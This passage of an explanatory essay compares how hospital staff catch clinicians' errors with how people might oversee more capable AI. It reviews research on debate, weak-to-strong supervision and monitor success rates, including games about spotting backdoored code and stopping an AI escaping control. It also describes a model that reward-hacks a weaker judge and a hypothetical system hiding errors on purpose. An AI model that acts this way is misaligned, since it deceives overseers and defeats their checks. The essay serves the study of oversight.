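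Colleagues may never learn that a nurse is worried. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* describes how nurses write their concerns in many parts of the electronic record, such as comments beside the vital signs, where other staff rarely read them. On a paper chart, a nurse could draw attention to a concern by circling a number in red or putting a coloured sheet at the front.

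Software called CONCERN is meant to make this worry visible. It uses patterns in what nurses document as a sign that they are watching a patient more closely, and turns them into a warning for the whole team. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* describes the plan for a randomised trial at two sites. The trial measures deaths, cardiac arrests, unexpected transfers to intensive care, length of stay and readmissions. Researchers can use these outcomes to tell whether patients do better when the team sees the warning, but not to work out what share of declining patients the nurses had noticed or how many of the declines began with a physician's error.

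In England, Martha's Rule lets patients, relatives and staff call for an urgent review by a different team if they think nobody is responding to a patient's decline. The rule is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after staff failed to respond to her family's concerns. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if the hospital had moved her to intensive care earlier.

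NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives the results of 13,481 calls since September 2024:

| Caller | Calls | About acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 (29%) |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 (20%) |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 (60%) |
| All | 13,481 | 4,336 (32%) |

Staff calls were twice as likely as family calls to concern acute deterioration, as their training would suggest. But families made so many more calls that they accounted for nearly two-thirds of the deterioration cases. Most relatives have no medical training, but they know how the patient normally looks and behaves.

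Of the 4,336 deterioration calls, 574 led to a transfer, such as to intensive care or a specialist, and 1,930 led to another change in treatment. The reviewing team gave only advice in the other 42 per cent. More than a third of the calls that did not concern acute deterioration raised another clinical concern, such as a delayed test or a problem with a medicine.

These figures don't give a catch rate. English hospitals admit about 1.5 million people a month, and NHS England does not know how many patients got worse without anybody calling. It also does not record how many of the calls exposed a wrong decision by a physician, and some patients get worse even when their treatment is correct.

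Families and staff also seem to notice deterioration that early warning scores miss. Hospitals calculate these scores from measurements such as heart rate and temperature to decide when a patient needs an urgent review. Between June 2025 and March 2026, 2,255 deterioration calls concerned patients who already had a score, and in 81 per cent of these calls the score was too low to trigger a review. Of those 1,816 calls, 69 per cent still led to a transfer or a change in treatment.

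The callers found patients who would have been left waiting if reviews had depended on the score alone. But the 81 per cent overstates how often the score misses a decline. A high score should prompt a review without a call, so calls are less likely to involve patients with high scores.

Use of the scheme is still growing. According to NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026), people had made 19,177 calls by July 2026, and hospitals are to extend the rule to emergency departments by March 2028. More calls could mean that people are catching more cases of patients getting worse, or only that more people know the number to call.

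Watching for decline will miss errors whose harm appears after the patient has gone home, such as overlooking a cancer. It also works poorly when harm from the treatment looks like symptoms of the disease.

### Who finds errors of judgement

When a patient dies under a surgeon's care in Australia, another surgeon usually reviews the case. *Non-technical error leading to patient fatalities in the Australian surgical population* (Ey, Kollias and colleagues, 2025) used these reviews to study errors that did not come from a lack of manual skill. The data covered every state and territory except New South Wales.

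The reviewing surgeons raised a serious concern about 3,829 of 30,971 deaths between 2012 and 2019. Ey and colleagues had enough information to examine 3,695 of these, and linked 2,354 to a non-technical error. Decision-making was at fault in 1,375 cases, or 37 per cent of those examined. Poor awareness of the situation contributed to 1,328, poor communication or teamwork to 357, and poor leadership to 128. Some deaths involved more than one kind of error.

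The consultant surgeons who flagged these cases had the record and knew that the patient had died. They had expertise that nurses and pharmacists lack, and the death gave them a reason to look for errors. Knowing the outcome may also have made some reasonable decisions look wrong to them. The audit covers only deaths, so it leaves out wrong decisions that patients survived.

The five people who classified the errors included two final-year medical students and two surgical trainees, and in a practice round they agreed more than 80 per cent of the time. But a consultant had already written an assessment of each case, and reading why a surgeon thinks a decision was wrong is much easier than noticing the error in the operating theatre.

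Non-technical errors became less common overall during the eight years, but decision errors did not decline significantly. Hospitals' efforts to improve teamwork may have improved communication more than decisions, though the study did not test this. Among the deaths examined, the odds of a decision error were 32 per cent higher after planned admissions than after emergency admissions. A planned admission usually leaves time for a second surgeon to question the decision beforehand, but this check is expensive because it requires someone as expert as the first surgeon.

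A language model might provide something like a second opinion more cheaply. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested one at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. Most of the clinicians whose work it checked were clinical officers, who have less training than physicians (three years of study and a year as supervised interns). The study therefore gives little evidence about whether a program can check someone more expert than itself, though it does test whether one can find errors of judgement in ordinary practice.

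The program used OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Each time the clinician finished part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the model reviewed what was there and returned a colour. Green meant no concern, yellow offered advice the clinician could open or ignore, and red produced a warning the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. The clinician always made the final decision.

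Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool then rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main part of the study, the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16 per cent, from about 35 to 29 per cent of visits, and treatment errors by 13 per cent, from about 57 to 49 per cent of visits.

These reductions differ from catch rates because they depend on whether the tool noticed an error, whether the clinician acted on the warning, and what clinicians learned from earlier warnings. During the first month, when clinicians had training but little encouragement to use the tool, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Penda then began coaching the clinicians and showing them how often they left red warnings unresolved. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red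 warning fell to 20 per cent, while it stayed at 40 per cent among clinicians who could not see the warnings. Clinicians with the tool also began to make fewer of the mistakes that set off red warnings.

The colours give a better idea of which errors the model could recognise. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 46 per cent of visits whose diagnosis ended in red, 35 per cent of those that ended in yellow and 21 per cent of those that ended in green. Diagnoses with a warning were therefore wrong more often, but the physicians still found errors in about a fifth of those the tool passed.

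Korom and colleagues do not report how many visits ended in each colour, but the confidence intervals imply roughly 320 red, 1,400 yellow and 1,240 green. On those numbers, counting only red as an objection would catch about 16 per cent of the diagnostic errors and question about 8 per cent of the sound diagnoses. Counting yellow as well would catch about 72 per cent of the errors, but it would also question about 52 per cent of the sound diagnoses.

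This is only a rough guide to the model's ability. Some clinicians had already corrected errors after a warning, so the errors left in the records were those that the tool had missed or that clinicians had not corrected despite a warning. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a diagnosis was wrong, which makes the difference between the colours less clear. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, so a current one might do better.

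The physicians judged only what the clinicians had written down. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can therefore improve the ratings more than it improves the care, and the largest reduction, 32 per cent, was in history-taking errors. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians. Eight days later, 3.8 per cent of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

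A randomised trial at Penda's clinics then measured patient outcomes, enrolling 9,691 people between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the rest. After adjustment, the result is compatible with anything from 45 per cent lower odds of failure to 8 per cent higher. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool again improved clinical decisions. Treatment seldom failed in either group, so any benefit from better decisions would be hard to detect in this outcome.

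### The same checker with a different mix of errors

Differences this large between types of error make a single catch rate hard to interpret. If a checker catches 75 per cent of comparison errors and 15 per cent of judgement errors, the overall rate depends on how many of each there are.

| Errors present | Comparison errors caught | Judgement errors caught | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
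| 70 comparison, 30 judgement | 52.5 | 4.5 | 57% |
| 30 comparison, 70 judgement | 22.5 | 10.5 | 33% |

The catch rate falls from 57 to 33 per cent, although the checker is exactly as good as before.

This can happen because the hospital has become safer. Suppose new ordering software prevents 57 of the 70 comparison errors in the first row and none of the judgement errors. That leaves 13 comparison errors and 30 judgement errors, which is the mix in the second row. The checker now catches about 14 of the 43 errors, so the catch rate drops to 33 per cent. But only 29 errors get past the checker, compared with 43 before the software. A manager who looked only at the catch rate might blame the checker for a drop that the software caused.

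A rising catch rate can also mislead. If a hospital's physicians become careless about typing doses, the checker will catch a larger share of the errors, but the number that reach patients will also rise.

Checking also changes the mix of errors. In the first row, judgement errors make up 30 per cent of all errors but 59 per cent of those the checker misses. Anyone who studies only the errors that harmed patients will therefore find a larger share of judgement errors than there is among all the errors physicians make.

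Surgical data probably have this bias. Suliburk, Buck and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Human Performance Deficiencies Associated With Surgical Adverse Events*, recorded 188 adverse events in 5,365 operations and attributed 106 of them to human error. Cognitive errors made up 99 of the 192 failings they identified, or 52 per cent. If the cognitive errors were all judgement errors, and the 192 failings were those left after the checker in the example, judgement errors would have been only about 24 per cent of the failings before checking. The categories do not match exactly, and operating theatres have several checks, but the direction of the bias should be the same.

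### Building a check around its target

A hospital that wants its staff to catch wrong-patient errors should include a separate checklist item that tells them to compare the wristband with the label. "Check the patient" is much less effective, and a reminder to think carefully may do nothing. For a dose based on weight, the checklist should tell the second nurse to find the weight and repeat the calculation, since few nurses will do this unprompted.

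A checklist can't cover every error. The typical pair in the opioid exercise completed one step in seven, and a longer list would probably not have helped them. It makes sense to limit the list to errors that are both dangerous and easy to miss, and to let software make any comparison that can be done with a bar-code reader.

Judging whether an order suits a patient probably needs to be a separate task, done with the patient's record open. A pharmacist who has only the order cannot tell an unusual but correct dose from a mistaken one, so must either query both or let both through.

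Timing also matters. Penda first considered having its tool review a visit when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to change it. Penda instead had the tool review each part of the record as the clinician finished it. Some clinicians still wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicine, so Penda had to persuade them to write earlier.

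A hospital can test whether these measures work by planting a fair number of errors of each type. A checker who finds three of 20 planted judgement errors has a measured rate of 15 per cent, but the true rate could be from about 3 to 38 per cent. The hospital should keep the mix of errors the same between tests, or compare only the rates for each type.

Errors of judgement are the hardest to plant in a fair test. The physicians who reviewed Penda's records often disagreed about whether a diagnosis was wrong. A hospital will therefore have to choose cases that its experts agree on, and these are likely to be clearer than the cases on the ward.

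## What the medical evidence implies for overseeing more capable AI

A nurse who could not diagnose a torn aorta can still stop a heparin pump that is running at the wrong rate. The optimistic case for AI oversight is that people can supervise systems more capable than themselves in the same way. A supervisor doesn't need equal skill, because many errors create a mismatch between two sources, break a known rule or lead to a visibly bad result. Several checks can together miss very little if each misses different errors. A supervisor who cannot tell whether a piece of work is sound can also refuse to use it.

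Jan Leike, who then worked at OpenAI on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many fields. For example, football fans can tell who is winning, and companies judge employees with far less effort than the job takes. His claim about AI was limited, in that he wanted AI systems to do alignment research and people to discard whatever they could not rigorously evaluate.

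Leike's best numbers come from NeurIPS, an AI conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed 77 per cent of the time on whether to accept a paper. That figure measures how often the committees agreed, not how often they caught errors. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5 per cent of the time, and two careful committees can overlook the same flaw.

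The blogger yondonfu notes in *Supervising unreliable experts* that organisations already use peer review and similar methods to supervise experts who know more than their managers. Leike's examples do not include hospital checks. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (2023) does use a clinical example, but it concerns teams of professionals overseeing AI tools, not AI that is more capable than they are. Using catch rates from pharmacies and wards as evidence about overseeing more capable AI goes further than these arguments, and is reasonable only if the conditions that help hospital checkers also hold for AI.

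### Conditions that help hospital checkers

Physicians, pharmacists and nurses share a language and part of their training, so a checker can usually follow a physician's explanation. This is partly true of current AI systems, which write in ordinary language. Many also write out their reasoning before they answer or act, so a person or another program can monitor it. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September, reports that monitoring this reasoning was less reliable for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor, although Astra did better on tests of whether it respects its limits. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts feared Astra's design would set a precedent and eventually lead to models whose reasoning people cannot read at all. A much more capable system could still state its conclusions in plain English, but its supervisors might be unable to follow how it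 reached them.

The gap in skill between physicians and checkers is also modest, and pharmacists scored higher in some tests of drug knowledge. Some comparisons between people and current AI look similar. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) put 3,957 safety-related questions to people and to Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Groups of three people answered 62.5 per cent correctly and the model 65.3 per cent. The researchers chose tasks on which both make mistakes, so the gap may be wider elsewhere. The gap between people and a much more capable system is large by definition. The closest hospital evidence for that case is discouraging, because the chemotherapy nurses caught no wrong clinical decisions.

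Physicians rarely try to hide their errors. If a physician types grams instead of milligrams, the overdose is visible on the order. An AI system can produce misleading work without intending to deceive, because training that rewards whatever a judge approves also rewards wrong answers that look right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed this in mathematics, where a model in training won more and more approval from a weaker AI judge while its answers got worse. So in some settings, overseers already cannot count on AI errors being as visible as a physician's. If a much more capable system had goals its developers did not intend, it might also hide errors deliberately, and a catch rate measured on honest mistakes would be a poor guide to how many of those errors overseers would catch. Leike concedes that work designed to mislead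 may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work.

A drug order does not go ahead until a pharmacist approves it. Developers can set up the same kind of check for AI, for instance by holding a change to a program until someone has reviewed it, and this would work no matter how capable the system was. But *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can act faster than people can review their work, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that people may be unable to override an irreversible action.

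The amount of work is a problem even when the system waits for approval. OpenAI tested Astra in a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. At the pace of the Xiamen pharmacists, about one prescription a minute, a person would need about 900 hours to check them, and reviewing code takes much longer than reading a prescription. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no research on how people could review the volume of work that automated AI research would produce. A company may also decide that checking costs too much. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) therefore distinguishes an organisation's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves. The Sydney children's hospital had enough nurses to do independent double checks, but the nurses almost never did them.

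Hospital staff also discover some errors by seeing the results. People can often check current AI this way, by running a program or comparing a mathematical answer with a known one. This works less well for research. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* points out that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. Leike is unsure how much easier it is, without real-world feedback, to evaluate work than to do it, for example when code might be too dangerous to run before someone reviews it. He also discusses a hypothetical AI system that designs a drug but cannot explain why the drug works. Trials would show quick harm but not very slow side effects. As capable systems work more on plans that take years, their supervisors can rely less on results.

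Finally, checkers often have information that the physician lacks, as the Boston nurses did about allergies. People who supervise AI may similarly know what a customer wanted or what is happening in a building. This advantage doesn't depend on skill, so it could last even when the AI is much more capable than they are. But supervisors can also lack information. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) points out that a company using another firm's model may have a capable monitor but not the logs and access the monitor needs. A separate record of what the system did would help such supervisors.

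### The optimist's reply

Optimists can reply that AI developers can also test their checks more thoroughly than any hospital can. The chemotherapy experiment tested only ten nurses, whereas a developer could plant 10,000 errors in an afternoon and run the same cases again after every change to the check. If the checker caught 90 per cent of them, the true rate for errors of that kind would almost certainly be within one percentage point of that figure. Leike describes a version of this method in which researchers deliberately make some AI answers worse and measure how well people notice, with and without help.

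Planted errors would also make OpenAI's figures easier to interpret. In the simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That is an intervention rate, so weaker monitoring could also have lowered it, though OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra did behave better. Planted misbehaviours would show whether the monitoring had changed too.

However, even a large test measures precisely only how often people catch the errors that somebody knew how to plant. To plant an error of judgement, researchers need to know the right answer, and nobody may know it when the system is more capable than every available expert. Researchers can prepare for this with an experiment called sandwiching, in which less expert people use an AI system to try to match the judgement of experts who know the answers. For example, a hospital could give nurses an AI assistant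 and ask them to find errors that reviewing surgeons had already identified. Success would show that AI assistance can close a known gap in skill, but not that it could close a larger one.

Checking can also get harder as the AI system improves. If a better model stops making slips but still makes errors of judgement, the checker catches a smaller share of its errors, as in the earlier example of new ordering software. AHRQ warns that people tend to monitor highly reliable automated systems poorly, so clinicians may miss the few errors that do occur. BMJ Future Health (2026) calls it a fragile assumption that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably correct a complex AI system's errors.

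The optimist also proposes giving the checker AI assistance, which has some early support. Leike reports that critiques written by a language model helped people find 50 per cent more flaws in a task that was not especially hard for them. Later experiments show that the kind of assistance matters a great deal.

### People checking AI with AI assistance

The people in Shi's experiment had real potential as checkers. On 12.7 per cent of all questions, they were right and the model was wrong, which means they correctly answered 36.7 per cent of the questions it got wrong. But on another 15.5 per cent they were wrong and the model was right, so replacing all its answers with theirs would introduce more errors than it fixed. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to 78 per cent, but the researchers' methods for deciding whom to trust did slightly worse, on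 average, than always using the more accurate of the two.

Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with reasons. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| Assistance | All questions, without and with help | Questions the model got wrong, without and with help |
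|---|---|---|
| Three answers from Sonnet | 62.5% to 61.7% | 36.7% to 20.6% |
| Partly completed task from Gemini | 62.5% to 64.5% | 36.2% to 21.8% |

With Gemini's help, people became slightly more accurate overall but much worse at catching the model's errors. A company that measured only overall accuracy would think the assistance had improved its oversight. People also approved more unsafe plans for AI agents when a model helped them. They judged 89.7 per cent of the detailed unsafe plans correctly without help, 81.2 per cent with Sonnet's help and 84.9 per cent with Gemini's.

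Assistance is a plausible cause of these drops, though Shi and colleagues do not claim it was the cause, because they did not design the comparison to establish one. On one set of questions, Gemini had filled in 96 per cent of the parts, so people were mostly reviewing its answers instead of working out their own. Sonnet's three options often did not help either. On two sets of questions, when its top answer was wrong but another option was right, people who picked one of the options chose the right one only 11 and 16 per cent of the time.

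Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had more success with fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They combined people's ratings with an AI system's based on how confident the AI was, and this worked better than either alone. People relied too much on an assistant that showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. This fits the hospital findings, since the better assistant gave people information and left the judgement to them. However, fact-checking is only one task, and Shi's team found no reliable way to combine people and AI across eight sets of questions.

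*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists other remedies, such as making people record their own judgement before they see the AI's and auditing a sample of cases in which the two agreed. The first is close to an independent double check, so it should help if people actually do it.

### Debates between stronger models

Another form of assistance is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Proponents hope that a judge who could not find the flaw in an argument can recognise it once an opponent points it out.

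The early results on debate depended on what the judge could see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 found that debate helped when only the debaters could read the text. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from debaters passing on information rather than from helping the judge evaluate expert work.

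Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 helped people who knew little about a scientific or technological development judge which of two statements about it was true. Accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it, but did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one statement. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so more than half of the gain from debate could have come from people abandoning wrong beliefs without learning which statement was true.

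Weaker AI judges did not benefit consistently from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. These judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than people did.

### Weaker AI models as supervisors

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in skill grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it. They measured the models' general ability with Elo scores, a rating system from chess, calculated here from which model's answers people prefer. At a gap of 400 points, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of 11.

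The researchers then estimated what would happen if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which supervised the next, and so on until the chain covered the whole 400 points. They chose the number of steps that gave the best odds.

| Game | What the supervisor has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a player who is secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
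| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its developer's control | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games only because a judge can succeed half the time by guessing. Every step in the chain also has to work, so if each of five steps succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain would succeed only 59 per cent of the time.

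These percentages are not forecasts for real systems. Engels and colleagues calculated them from trends fitted to the games, in which the models played assigned roles and the deliberate flaws were often obvious to people. Encouragingly, in three of the four games, greater general ability helped the supervisor more than its opponent. But for any given gap in ability, success depended heavily on the task, as it does in hospitals.

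*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that oversight can sometimes be useful despite a large gap in skill. A stronger model attempted programming problems or logic puzzles, and a weaker judge decided whether each solution was correct. In some runs, the stronger model also acted as a critic, saying whether it agreed with the solution and why. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

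| Stronger model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 points, could be chance |
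| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 points, could be chance |

The critic helped most in the two pairs with the largest gaps, but those pairs worked on logic puzzles and the others on programming, so the task may explain part of the difference. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. Nurses also checked less carefully when working in pairs, though the drop was much smaller.

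Further argument added little to the benefit of a single critique, which is encouraging for anyone who needs a check that takes little effort. But the critic was as capable as the system it criticised, and nobody had trained it to mislead the judge, so the experiment shows what a weaker judge can do with a capable and mostly honest helper.

Judging is harder during training, because the stronger model gets repeated chances to learn what the judge approves. In Kenton's experiment, the judge could solve about 67 per cent of the mathematics problems itself. The model it helped train reached a peak accuracy of 72.6 per cent without a critic and 74.7 per cent with one. Training with an answer key reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap. Accuracy also held up as training continued with the critic but fell without it. This stability matters more than the two-point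 gain, because a developer with no answer key would not know when to stop training. However, the researchers had to restrict the critic because it too could learn to exploit the judge.

Another approach is to accept that the supervisor will make mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues trained strong models on answers labelled by weaker ones. They hoped that a strong model would use what it had already learned to depart from the labels that were wrong. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows mathematically that the strong model can outperform the weak one under certain assumptions, but also that a poor weak model limits the strong one and that too much training leads the strong model to copy the weak one's errors. Even when this approach works, it does not give people a way to tell which of the strong model's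 answers are right.

Giving the weaker model an easier job may also help. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), weaker models improved stronger ones by criticising their answers, which the researchers consider easier than judging them outright. Similarly, a pharmacist can point out a missing blood test without being able to plan the treatment. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), stronger models worked together to resolve their disagreements, and weak judges then did better than with debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. This method would probably be less reliable if one of the stronger models were trying to mislead the others.

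*The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports the experiment most like the hospital checklists, in which AI monitors had to notice mismatches that a 20-line program could detect. Seven models averaged 58.9 per cent, not far above chance, but 83.8 per cent when given a procedure for what to compare. The models' general ability did not predict how well they did without the procedure, although the test was too small to rule out a moderate effect. White's chemotherapy nurses improved similarly when their checklist included an instruction to compare the wristband with the label. In both cases, someone who already understood the error had to write the instruction, which may not be possible for errors that only a more capable system would understand.

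The Boston researchers measured checking during ordinary work, but none of these experiments did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or similar methods in production, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* says it is too early to rank the methods for agents in real use.
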